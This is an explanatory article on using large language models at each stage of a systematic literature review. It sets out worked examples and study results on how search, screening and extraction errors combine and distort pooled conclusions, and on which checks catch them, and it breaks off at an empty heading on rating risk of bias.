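# AI at every stage of a literature review: whether it distorts the conclusions, and which checks help

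## The research workflow and what counts as a distorted conclusion

A literature review collects what researchers have found about a question and draws a conclusion from it. In a systematic review, the authors fix their methods in advance so that another team could repeat the work. If the studies report comparable numbers, the authors may combine them in a meta-analysis to get a single effect size, called the pooled estimate. A systematic review usually takes a team 6 to 18 months, according to *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020).

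Researchers now do parts of a literature review, and sometimes all of it, with large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to process and produce language. LLMs and people both make mistakes, many of which do no harm to the review. The mistakes that matter to readers are those that change its conclusion.

### From question to written review

Suppose a team wants to review whether a walking programme helps older people with insomnia to sleep longer. *Searching for studies* (2022), a set of training slides from Cochrane, the largest producer of systematic reviews in medicine, lists ten steps for a review. In the first three, which come before any searching, the team defines the question, plans the eligibility criteria and plans the methods. The resulting protocol governs every later decision. In this example, the team must decide what "older" means, which programmes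 count, what comparison group a trial needs and how it must have measured sleep. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI on 422 published meta-analyses, groups such criteria under population, intervention or exposure, comparison, and outcome. An LLM can draft them, but Xie and colleagues found that its criteria can differ considerably from the experts'.

For the search, a specialist turns the protocol into database queries, joining synonyms with AND and OR. LLMs can draft these queries, and other software removes records duplicated across databases, according to *PARIS* (2026), which describes an automated review system. Some services don't require such queries. Elicit's *AI for research & decision-making* advertises a search by meaning over 138 million papers that doesn't require users to know the right keywords. The search produces a list of records, mostly titles and abstracts,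 for the next stage, and a trial missing from that list is left out of the review without anyone having rejected it.

Screening means deciding which of those records are eligible, first from the abstract and then from the full text. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* requires at least two people to judge each study independently and to agree beforehand how they will settle disagreements. An LLM can apply the same criteria to thousands of abstracts and attach a reason to each decision. In one evaluation that *PARIS* cites, 18 LLMs cut one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93% across three reviews, and the result depended strongly on how the team had worded its eligibility criteria. A loose phrase from the first stage can therefore cause the review to lose studies at the third. Suppose that ten trials of walking pass screening.

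The reviewers now rate each trial's risk of bias, meaning how far its design or conduct could have skewed its result, for instance because many participants dropped out. Software has long helped with this step. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) mentions RobotReviewer, a language-processing tool for clinical trials. General-purpose LLMs can also produce ratings, but the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a source-linked digest of studies on such tools, finds that they have not been shown to be good enough to make these judgments alone. The ratings affect how much confidence the team places in the final result.

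Somebody must also read the ten reports in full and copy the facts that the review needs into a table: how many people took part, how long each group slept, and how much the results varied. This step is called data extraction. LLMs can fill in the table from the papers, but *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, a tutorial from July 2026, warns that they leave out outcomes and make up numbers, and that these errors may enter the calculation unnoticed. People miscopy numbers too. After this point the team works mostly from the table, and can't tell from the table alone which figures are wrong.

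In the synthesis, the team combines the ten results, using statistics if possible and argument otherwise. Software has long done the arithmetic, and an LLM can now set up and run it. Judging what the results mean together is harder than describing each one. Thomas and Hair devote a slide to this point in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, their slides on guidance for the responsible use of AI in reviews: "Summarisation is not synthesis". Finally, the team writes the review, stating what it found, how sure it is and to whom the findings apply. LLMs write fluently, but that helps little if the text cites works that do not exist or omits a qualifier such as "in people over 65".

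### An assistant, a chain of tools, or one system

A team can use AI at a single point in this sequence. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), written for Cochrane and three similar bodies, suggests that AI could serve as the second "reviewer" in rapid reviews, where often only one person screens the abstracts. People still do the rest of the work and see all of the AI's output.

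A team can also link separate tools, each with its own job. *Google Antigravity* (Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tools, both add-ons for Google's agent platform. One helps scientists curate datasets, and the other verifies citations. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) links the stages more closely, using AI agents that screen papers and then extract data. The agents store a reason for every screening decision and a source for every extracted value.

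A deep research system takes a question and returns a long report with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. According to the paper, most systems before 2024 handled a single research task, and from 2024 developers began to build agents that run several in sequence. Xue and colleagues object that deep research tools keep no record of which studies they excluded or where their values come from. Xie and colleagues object that the tools mostly pick documents by topic or text quality, whereas a protocol would define what counts as evidence.

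The boundaries between stages are not sharp. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that runs a whole meta-analysis but still searches, screens and assesses full texts in separate stages. Because the stages were separate, its developers could trace why it missed two of the seven studies in a human benchmark. The search did not find one, and the program could not obtain the PDF of the other.

Separate stages also allow planned checkpoints, where a person or a program tests the output of one stage before the next stage uses it. *Usable Is Not Enough* argues for a checkpoint after screening, so that researchers can correct the AI's decisions before these influence the synthesis. If a deep research system shows only its finished report, the user can check the report against its sources but cannot check the studies that are missing from it.

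### The same ten trials, four conclusions

Suppose the ten walking trials all enrolled people over 65 with insomnia and found gains in sleep of 26, 12, 10, 9, 8, 6, 5, 4, 2 and −2 minutes per night, each with a standard error of 10 minutes. Because the trials are equally precise, the pooled estimate is the plain average, 8.0 minutes. Its standard error is 10/√10, or about 3.2, which gives a 95% confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) of 1.8 to 14.2 minutes. A guideline panel has announced that it will recommend the programme if the estimated gain is at least 10 minutes.

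| What happened | Pooled gain in minutes (95% interval) | Conclusion in the review | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound handling | 8.0 (1.8 to 14.2) | In people over 65 with insomnia, walking adds about 8 minutes of sleep, less than the panel asks for | – |
| The search misses the trial with a gain of 26 | 6.0 (−0.5 to 12.5) | There is no clear evidence that walking lengthens their sleep | Certainty |
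| Someone copies a gain of 6 as 60 | 13.4 (7.2 to 19.6) | Walking adds about 13 minutes, enough for a recommendation | Size |
| The writer drops the population | 8.0 (1.8 to 14.2) | Walking adds about 8 minutes of sleep | Scope |

The last three conclusions are distorted. A review's conclusion is distorted if its direction, size, certainty or scope changes because of how the evidence was handled, rather than because of the evidence itself. A review that faithfully reports poor trials, including their poor ratings, is not distorted.

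Very similar errors can leave the conclusion unchanged. If the search had missed the trial with a gain of 8 minutes, the other nine would still average 8.0, with an interval of 1.5 to 14.5. If someone had copied the 6 as a 7, the estimate would have been 8.1. A careful team would want to fix both errors, but no reader would act differently because of them.

Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, using five hypothetical studies whose pooled risk ratio is 2.65 (1 would mean no difference between the groups). The ratio barely changes, to 2.63, if a review includes only the study with the most weight, but it falls to 0.52 if the review includes only the study with the least weight, which reverses the direction of the effect. The review misses four of the five studies in both cases, so counting missing studies would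 not show which omission changed the conclusion.

They then tried it on real data. From 32 Cochrane reviews with 824 numerical results, they removed included publications at random and calculated the results again. Counting any difference beyond rounding as a change, losing one publication per review changed 4.6% of the results, and losing five changed 24%. Of the roughly 200 results that changed after five losses, about 80 could no longer be calculated because no study was left. The published counts imply that only about eight others switched sign. The rest shifted without switching sign. About half of these results had rested on one or two studies to begin with. The simulation also removed publications at random, whereas a search tool may keep missing the same kind of study, and it did not cover dropped qualifiers, which leave every number unchanged.

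### Counting errors in screening

Most tests of AI in reviews count right and wrong decisions but do not examine the review's conclusion. They judge the decisions against a reference standard, the set of answers that the testers treat as correct. In screening, this is usually the list of studies that a completed human review included. The invented counts below are for one person screening 2,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant by the reference standard.

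| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener keeps | 87 | 395 | 482 |
| Screener rejects | 13 | 1,505 | 1,518 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of relevant studies that the screener keeps, 87 of 100, or 87%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it rejects, 1,505 of 1,900, or 79%. Precision is the share of the kept records that are relevant, 87 of 482, or 18%. Low recall removes evidence from the review, while low precision mostly adds work, because somebody has to read and reject the 395 irrelevant papers.

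The counts in the table above are invented, but the rates come from *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020). In that study, 280 people on an online platform made 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts, with two published reviews as the reference standard. A single screener had a recall of 86.6% and a specificity of 79.2%, while two screeners together had a recall of 97.5% and a specificity of 68.7%. In the table, a second screener would recover ten or eleven of the 13 lost studies and send about 200 more irrelevant papers on to full-text reading. More recently, a trained online crowd sorted 10,198 records for the review *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* and found 109 of the 123 eligible studies, or 89%, which is close to the recall of a single screener.

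Wang and colleagues checked the decisions professional reviewers made when screening abstracts for 25 systematic reviews, all carried out by one American centre between 2010 and 2017. Two people had screened each abstract, and Wang and colleagues compared every decision with the final list of included studies. Overall, 10.76% of the decisions were wrong, and the error rate ranged from 5.76% in haematology to 21.11% in primary care.

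This figure counts both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions, and most are wrong inclusions, so it doesn't mean that reviewers miss a tenth of the evidence. For every 100 records, two screeners made 200 decisions and about 21.5 errors. Only about 5.5 of the 100 records reached the final list. At least one screener had to keep a study for it to get there, so each study on the list could account for at most one wrong exclusion. That means roughly three-quarters of the errors, or more, were wrong inclusions. Many of these were reasonable caution about a vague abstract, and Wang and colleagues say that poor abstracts make some errors unavoidable. However, the error count leaves out any study that both screeners wrongly rejected, because it never reached the final list.

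A combined error rate is thus a poor way to judge AI. A program that rejected every record in those 25 reviews would have missed every relevant study, yet it would have been wrong only about 5.5% of the time, half as often as the people. Recall is a fairer basis for comparison, as long as specificity is reported with it.

Perfection is also the wrong benchmark, partly because nobody can measure it. The reference standard comes from people with the error rates just described, so when a program finds a study that both reviewers wrongly excluded, the find is scored as an error. A team that rejects AI still relies on one or two tired people who miss studies. Wang and colleagues conclude that a tool with human-like error rates may be good enough to replace one of the two reviewers in a screening pair.

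Whether AI screening seems better than human screening depends largely on which humans it is compared with. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* reports that two older models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept between 90% and 100% of the eligible studies at the abstract stage across five reviews. That looks better than the 86.6% kept by a single human screener, but the lower end is worse than the 97.5% kept by the pair of screeners that Cochrane requires. These comparisons are rough because the reviews differ. Thomas and Hair note that the field has not agreed on what level of performance is good enough. Flemyng and colleagues leave that decision to each review team, which should consider who will use the review and how much risk of a changed conclusion those users can tolerate.

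## How errors at separate stages combine in theory

A recall figure describes only one stage of a review, but a team that uses AI from the search to the final draft risks errors at every stage. There is a simple argument that these risks multiply. Suppose a claim passes through four stages, each of which leaves it intact with probability 0.95. The chance that it survives all four is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so nearly one claim in five is damaged even though each stage looks safe on its own.

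### The premises behind 0.81

The argument assumes that every stage can damage a claim, that later stages don't repair the damage, that the stages err independently, and that a damaged claim matters to the review's conclusion. Errors would combine in the same way if four people worked in sequence, so this argument alone isn't evidence that AI is the riskier choice.

The premise people usually criticize is that errors are independent. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on reducing LLM errors in industry, gives the general formula, pⁿ for n items that are each correct with probability p. It also acknowledges that LLM output violates the independence assumption, because one misread constraint can spoil everything that depends on it. If the error rate of each stage is fixed, however, more claims survive when errors cluster on the same claims. Suppose each of the four stages damages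 5 claims in 100. Then 95 survive if the same five difficult claims fail every time, and 80 survive if each stage damages a different five. Independent errors would leave about 81, which is close to the worst case.

The main danger is that an early error raises the error rate of later stages. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses a simple model of this in which step t fails with probability q(1+c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the failure rate on clean input and c measures how strongly earlier errors affect later steps. With q at 5% and c at 0.2, the four stages fail 5%, 6%, 7.2% and 8.6% of the time, and the chance that all four succeed drops to 0.76. The value 0.2 is only an illustration, since the paper fits neither parameter to data. But the model shows why a team can't estimate the reliability of the whole review by testing each stage on clean input and multiplying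 the success rates.

Later stages can also correct earlier errors. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) inserted wrong numbers into the step-by-step solutions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to school maths problems. A wrong number at the second step lowered accuracy by 14.64%, and one at the fourth and final step lowered it by 51.69%, so the model evidently recovered from many of the early errors. However, the model still had the original problem and could recalculate the number, whereas someone screening a list of records cannot restore a trial that the search never found.

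Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2026) warn in *LLM4SCREENLIT* that a wrong exclusion may lose evidence permanently. They also discuss a 2024 test of ChatGPT-4 on two software engineering reviews, in which the model wrongly rejected 16 papers from one review and 35 from the other. Only 2 and 4 of these still counted as lost after full-text screening, because a wrong rejection does not affect the final selection if the full text would have ruled the paper out anyway.

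### Random loss and slanted loss

Losing mostly one kind of study does more harm than losing studies at random. Forty trials of equal size, twenty with an effect of 0.4 and twenty with an effect of 0, have an average effect of 0.20. If the search loses 10% of them at random, the expected average of the remaining 36 is still 0.20. The actual average will typically differ from that by about 0.01, and the confidence interval will be about 5% wider.

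Now suppose the search keeps 95% of the positive trials but only 75% of the null ones, perhaps because abstracts with a clear result match the query better. Nineteen positive and fifteen null trials remain, and their average effect is 0.224. If screening then keeps the same percentages of the remaining positive and null trials, the average rises to 0.246.

| Stages passed | Trials left after random loss | Expected average | Trials left after slanted loss (positive + null) | Average |
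|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.20 | 20 + 20 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 36 | 0.20 | 19 + 15 | 0.224 |
| 2 | 32.4 | 0.20 | 18.1 + 11.3 | 0.246 |
| 4 | 26.2 | 0.20 | 16.3 + 6.3 | 0.288 |

Each slanted stage multiplies the ratio of positive to null trials by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27. A larger literature doesn't reduce this slant. With 4,000 trials instead of 40, the chance movement under random loss would almost vanish, but four slanted stages would still give 0.288. This is more worrying than the 0.81 because it leaves reviewers confident in a wrong number, whereas random loss only makes them less certain of the right one. A team that uses the same model to search and screen has some reason to expect the same slant at both stages.

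Norman, Leeflang and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, argue that an incomplete search can be as unbiased as a complete one if the studies it finds are essentially a random sample. They simulated screening for 48 Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests, using an older machine-learning program that ranks records by likely relevance, and stopped before screening every record. On average, they had found only 70% of the relevant studies, but the average error in the main estimates was 1.3%. They would expect an error of about 2% just from someone repeating the original calculations.

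Their paper also describes earlier work on searches restricted to PubMed, a medical database. The restriction changed the estimate by 5% or more in 19% of meta-analyses, but as often in one direction as the other. It can also introduce bias, because studies that are in Embase, another database, but not PubMed report consistently smaller effects, though there are probably too few of them to visibly shift most pooled estimates. The 1.3% figure is reassuring only for one ranking program and one kind of review. An LLM that tends to select clear, positive abstracts could have the same recall but do more harm.

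### What a second checker adds

Multiplication can also help a team. If 10% of the extracted values are wrong and a checker catches 70% of the errors, 3% of the values remain wrong. An independent second checker who catches 70% of the remaining errors reduces this to 0.9%, but one who misses the same errors as the first leaves it at 3%. If ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), they both miss a share of 0.09 + 0.21ρ of the original errors. A correlation of 0.4 therefore leaves about 1.7% of the values wrong.

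All of this assumes that every caught error is corrected. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that, in the multi-stage LLM pipelines it studied, between 53% and 94% of the revisions made after a detection were wrong. At those rates, catching 70% of the errors would reduce a 10% error rate only to between 6.7% and 9.6%. A person with the source paper open should do better at replacing a miscopied number, but a team still can't estimate the remaining errors from the catch rate alone.

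Some teams let several checkers vote. If any two of n checkers have the same correlation ρ between their errors, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The derivation in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares variances. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and so has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the average of n independent votes is p(1 − p)/n. Correlated votes add n(n − 1) covariance terms of ρp(1 − p) each, which multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary just as much.

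When ρ is 0.4, two checkers count as 1.4 independent votes, five as 1.9, ten as 2.2 and a hundred as 2.5. No panel can exceed 1/ρ, or 2.5 here. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to Kish (1965) and estimates that nine LLM judges count as 2.18 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates 3.51 votes for ten other judges.

Some designers assume the correlation is zero. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats repeated runs of a model as independent if they use different random seeds, so that majority voting cancels the errors. That may be reasonable for random slips, but the model can repeat an error it learned in training in every run, even with a new seed.

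The correlation is also easy to measure wrongly. Two excellent screeners agree on almost every record because both are right, so their agreement doesn't show whether they share errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates the correlation separately among items with the same true answer. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the formula compares the variances of raw average errors directly only if the checkers' errors have equal variances, which isn't the case for a panel of one strong model and four weak ones.

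### How little a spot check can rule out

A team can look for wrongly excluded studies by re-reading a random sample of the records that the AI rejected. Suppose 2,000 rejected records include 6 eligible studies, and the team re-reads 200. Each eligible study has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance of missing all six is about 0.9⁶, or 53%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team would have to re-read about 39% of the records, or nearly 790, and it might still miss the other five.

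Finding no eligible studies in a sample of 200 excluded records limits how many the screening is likely to have missed. If the excluded records held 29 or more eligible studies, a sample of that size would miss them all less than 5% of the time. They could still hold 28, so in a review that had included 100 studies, screening recall could be as low as 78%.

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of 1,522 papers, reports a check of this kind. A second reader checked 122 of the 591 excluded records, covering all 41 reasons for exclusion, and found seven eligible papers. The team restored those and estimated that about 21 more remained among the other 469 records, giving an estimated screening recall of 98.6%. The team notes that this figure covers only the records that the searches returned.

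More certainty requires more reading. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes a rule that uses the same kind of sampling statistics to decide when people can stop screening. The rule fell short of its target of 95% recall in only 0.59% of runs, but it saved just 17% of the work.

Testing an AI screener on a sample before using it is also limited by the scarcity of eligible studies. If 5% of abstracts are relevant, a sample of 200 contains about ten relevant ones. A screener with a true recall of only 74% would keep all ten about 5% of the time, even if abstracts were independent and equally difficult. Abstracts rarely meet those conditions, so Madeyski and colleagues advise against confidence intervals based on the binomial distribution. They recommend drawing repeated subsamples without replacement and deciding beforehand how much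 lost evidence is acceptable.

### Why a finished report hides omissions

A team that skips these checks and verifies only the final text can overlook a missing trial. In the walking example, a report that misses one of the ten trials can still cite the other nine and describe each correctly. A checker who compares every sentence with its source will find no mistake, because nothing in the text shows that the tenth trial exists.

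No checker, however careful, can catch omissions like this. If omissions account for 2 percentage points of the earlier 10% error rate, and each checker catches 70% of the other errors, one checker leaves an error rate of 4.4% and two independent checkers leave 2.7%. Adding more checkers can't bring the rate below 2%.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI reviewers in deep research systems often work from the same evidence as the writer, so they test whether the report is consistent with that evidence and can miss errors made at earlier stages. The paper argues that checking a finished report is too late to stop errors from building up, and proposes that the system check claims while it is still writing. That would help with unsupported claims, but it would not find a trial missing from the evidence unless the check included a new search.

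A second search can also help estimate how many studies are missing. Suppose one search finds 40 eligible studies, an independent one finds 36, and 30 appear in both. The first search found 30 of the second's 36, or five-sixths. If it found the same share of all eligible studies, about 48 exist, and the two searches together found 46 of them. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the searches are independent. If both are limited to papers in English, they overlap more than independent searches would, and the literature seems more completely covered than it is.

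### Why a leaky process can still reach the right conclusion

The weakest premise of the multiplication argument is that every damaged claim matters. If a conclusion needed all twenty of its claims to survive, and each had a 0.81 chance of surviving, the conclusion would survive less than 2% of the time. Conclusions of reviews survive much more often than that, partly because studies of the same question tend to repeat one another's findings.

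Kusa and colleagues cite a test of shortened searches on 60 Cochrane reviews. Searching one database, plus either a second database or the reference lists, led to the opposite conclusion in only 2% of cases. But redundancy protects large reviews best. Norman and colleagues cite related work in which conclusions changed in 36% of randomly sampled reviews but only 11% of those with at least ten studies, and the usual change was a loss of confidence.

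Errors can also cancel out. Suppose somebody miscopies 16 of the 40 effects by 0.1 each. The average moves by 0.04 if all the errors point the same way, but typically by about 0.01 if their directions are random.

Meta-analyses done by people seem to benefit from both kinds of protection. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* (Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues, 2025) rechecked 41 meta-analyses on sexual signals in animals against their sources. On average, these had missed 16% of the relevant effect sizes in the studies they used, and at least 10% of the studies they should have used. Correcting the data changed the interpretation in only 5 of the 41. This probably understates the effect of the errors, because the team re-read only about a fifth of the original studies. When the team reanalysed 15 of the meta-analyses using only re-read studies, the interpretation changed in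 3.

*Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* reports that single human screeners missed a median of 5% of studies in an earlier test, with a range of 0% to 58%. In another test, using one screener substantially changed the conclusions in 3 of 6 screenings.

Consistency is another advantage of AI. A program doesn't tire after 5,000 abstracts, and if it misapplies a criterion in the same way throughout, the team can correct the instruction and run it again. With five human screeners, the team would have to find five sets of habits. But those habits may partly cancel out, whereas a program's repeated error produces slanted loss. Consistency is therefore most valuable when somebody checks for the program's systematic mistakes.

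This arithmetic cannot show how often AI distorts real reviews, because the result depends on the rate assumed for each stage. If each stage preserves 99% of claims instead of 95%, four stages preserve 96%; at 90% per stage, they preserve only 66%. To find the real rates, researchers have to measure errors on the flawed input that each stage actually receives, separately for positive and null studies. They also need to know how often checkers miss the same errors, how many caught errors are repaired correctly, and how often the remaining errors change a conclusion. To tell whether AI distorts reviews more than human teams do, they need the same measurements for those teams.

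## Tests of AI at finding, selecting and appraising sources

Most measured error rates come from tests of a single stage, in which researchers give a model clean input and compare its output with what experts did. In these tests, AI misses far more when searching for sources than when screening them, although the search and screening tests use very different reference standards.

### Finding the papers that experts cite

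*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven deep research agents could find papers when given only the topic of a survey. The reference standard was 3,815 papers cited in 72 highly cited surveys of research on LLMs, about 53 per survey. Each survey had a figure that sorted the literature into categories, and annotators matched the papers to those categories.

The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of them, or about 11 per survey. Its average over three runs was lower, at 17.8%. The other six agents found between 3% and 15%. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the test with three newer agents:

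| Agent | Papers listed per survey | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (original test) | 35 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66 | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94 | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171 | 25.1% | 8.0% |

The newer agents had slightly higher recall, mainly because they listed more papers. The comparison may understate their progress, because they had a harder task. An agent given a survey's exact title can look up the survey, so Zhang and colleagues gave the newer agents a neutral description of the topic and told them not to copy existing surveys. The length of the list also limits recall, so o3's could not have exceeded about 67% even if all 35 of its papers had been correct.

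An expert's reference list may not be a fair benchmark. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) had an LLM rate how relevant the references in 250 computer science papers were to the papers citing them. It rated only 51% of the references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the papers chosen by the best AI rankings. The human authors were also 2.5 times as likely to cite themselves or a co-author, though such citations made up only about 5% of their lists.

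The judge was given only the title and abstract of each cited work, so it would give a low score to a paper cited for its software or for a standard method. The results therefore don't show that half of the experts' references were poor choices. The AI rankings relied on the same kind of comparison, which gave them an advantage. Sahu and colleagues also did not check the judge against human ratings. A more serious problem is that neither study included a second expert's search on the same topic. If two experts would share only half of their references, 25% is a much better score than it appears.

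Sahu and colleagues also built their own search system, which raised recall from below 20% to above 80%. But it started from the full text of the finished paper, which nobody has at the start of a review, and it reached 80% only with about 10,000 candidates per paper. Roughly 30 of those would be works the paper cited. Among its top 100 candidates, the best version found 22% of the cited works, a share similar to that found by the agents in *TaxoBench*.

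A systematic review team can handle a long list of search results because it screens them, but someone who relies on a deep research system gets only a few dozen papers. An expert's references are a reasonable test of whether such a system finds the works that specialists consider central, but a poor test of whether it finds every eligible study, which a pooled estimate requires.

### Which papers AI favours

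Missing certain kinds of paper does more harm to a review than missing papers at random, so it matters which papers AI tends to find. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined the references that ten models produced and kept those that existed. Between 77% and 92% of these were open access, compared with 50% to 55% of the published literature. The models also tended to cite well-known work. For each of the two GPT-5 models, the median reference had more than 1,000 citations. The paper suggests that open-access articles dominate because they are the most plentiful in training data. People also tend to cite well-known papers, so comparing the models' references with human reference lists would be more informative than comparing them with the whole literature.

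Findings conflict on whether models favour newer or older papers. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments in which models favoured recent papers, highly cited papers and prestigious journals. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that models cited older papers than people did, most clearly when they cited a work to contrast it with another. In those cases, GPT-5.1 chose papers that were 2.8 years older on average, and three other models chose papers that were 1.6 to 3.1 years older. A review that favours older papers could miss the latest challenge to its conclusion.

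Data on people who use AI to search are more encouraging. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, readers who reached the preprint server arXiv through Bing opened a wider range of documents than those who came through Google. It also reports that authors who used LLMs cited newer and less-cited work. These authors may have differed from others in ways that the data don't capture, but the contrast with the reference-list experiments makes sense, because here people, rather than the model, chose what to open and cite. The preference for famous papers may therefore be strongest when a model supplies references without a person selecting them.

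These findings do not establish whether AI search favours papers in English, but screening provides a little evidence. The five reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* had only three eligible papers that were not in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 kept all three after reading the full text, and Qwen 2.5 rejected two.

The wording of a question can also slant the answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models that answer health questions from documents supplied to them. Their answers were correct most often when the question leaned towards the correct answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it leaned the other way. This shows that wording affects how models use evidence, but not that it changes which evidence they find.

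*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tests something closer to the search itself. The experiment used fixed sets of documents about invented worlds and varied which evidence the agents saw first. This order affected their final answers more when they searched for and opened the documents themselves than when they received everything at once. A leading question could plausibly slant a review in the same way, by bringing up one side's papers first. Searching with opposite wordings and pooling the results would be a simple precaution.

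### Screening: high recall in some reviews, low in others

Once the records are in hand, models do much better. The five reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, published in August 2026, covered treatments, cost-effectiveness and emulated trials, which are analyses of routine data designed to imitate a randomised trial. The published counts for the abstract stage add up as follows:

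| Model and release date | Eligible studies kept (of 181) | Recall in the worst and best review | Records left to read (of 10,819) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | 179 | 90% and 100% | 824 |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 176 | 90% and 100% | 1,026 |
| Qwen 2.5, September 2024 | 148 | 77% and 89% | 377 |

All three models removed more than 90% of the reading. Qwen removed the most but lost 33 eligible studies, compared with two for Gemini. The results for individual reviews are less certain than the totals. In a review of hernia surgery, Gemini and Llama each kept all 18 eligible studies, but that result is compatible with a true recall of 77%.

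Wang, Qasem and colleagues had worse results with two other Llama models. Their review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026), tested the models on 150 records that people had also screened, 80 of them relevant. Llama 3.3 kept 54 of the 80 (67.5%) and Llama 4 Scout kept 64 (80%). The review itself may have lost fewer studies, because people settled disagreements between the models and checked decisions a model had marked as uncertain. But nobody had reason to recheck a study that both models confidently rejected. Based on the published counts, there could be anywhere from 0 to 16 such studies among the 80.

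Wang, Qasem and colleagues describe their sample as random, and 53% of it was relevant. At that rate, about 1,000 of the review's 1,888 records should have passed screening, but only 390 did, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. Either the sample was not representative or people applied the criteria more loosely to it than the team did in the review. In both cases, the 67.5% and 80% may not apply to the actual screening.

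Different instructions probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. The prompt in the five reviews told the models to keep a study unless its abstract clearly contradicted a criterion, whereas to keep a record in the emergency-department review, the models had to find that it met all three criteria. A stricter rule also seems to have led Gemini to reject some eligible studies in one of the five reviews. It kept all 30 eligible studies based on their abstracts, but rejected three to five of them when it read the full texts under a rule to reject studies if information was unclear.

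In the 2024 test of ChatGPT-4 on two software engineering reviews, the choice of rating threshold alone affected how many relevant papers were rejected. The model rated papers on a numerical scale, and keeping only those rated 5 or higher meant wrongly rejecting 35 of the 148 relevant papers in one review. According to Madeyski and colleagues, a threshold of 4 would have reduced the wrong rejections to 20 but raised the number of irrelevant papers kept from 27 to 68.

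Models also misread the selection criteria in different ways. In the five reviews, Gemini sometimes rejected studies of people over 70 although the criteria allowed all adults. Llama struggled when a study described its comparison group only as "standard care". Qwen sometimes treated a list headed "any of the following" as requiring every item. Such repeated mistakes can skew which studies are lost, but a team can find and correct them by reading the rejected studies in a pilot.

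### What a missed study should cost

Madeyski and colleagues tested 18 models on a physiotherapy review and showed that accuracy can rank models poorly. Gemma 7B classified 96.2% of the abstracts correctly but found none of the 172 relevant papers. Llama 3.1 8B classified only 91.8% correctly but found 82 of the relevant papers.

They propose reporting "Lost Evidence", the share of relevant papers that the screener misses (one minus recall). To compare models, they also suggest counting each missed paper as ten errors and each irrelevant paper kept as one. Llama 3.1 8B missed 90 papers and kept 281 irrelevant ones, for a total of 10 × 90 + 281 = 1,181. A larger model, Llama3-Athene 70B, missed 125 and kept 82 irrelevant ones, for a total of 1,332. The smaller model is therefore the better screener by this measure, although the larger one was right more often (95.4%).

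The weights are unequal because a needless inclusion only wastes reading time, but the exact ratio is a matter of judgement. Madeyski and colleagues advise asking the people who will use the review and testing whether other ratios change the ranking. One team they cite used 30 to 1.

Their preferred overall score is a weighted Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for guessing. It counts each relevant paper ten times. It also gives credit for correct rejections, so it can rank results differently from the simple cost. In the other software engineering review, lowering ChatGPT-4's threshold kept two more relevant papers and 18 more irrelevant ones. The lower threshold did slightly better on the simple cost (175 against 177), but the higher one did clearly better on the weighted coefficient (0.33 against 0.20).

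Neither score takes account of which studies the screener missed, so although Lost Evidence is a better warning than accuracy, it does not measure distortion. Few teams measure even this much. Of the 29 papers on LLM screening that Madeyski and colleagues examined, five claimed workload savings, and none of those five quantified the harm from missed studies.

### Rating the risk of bias

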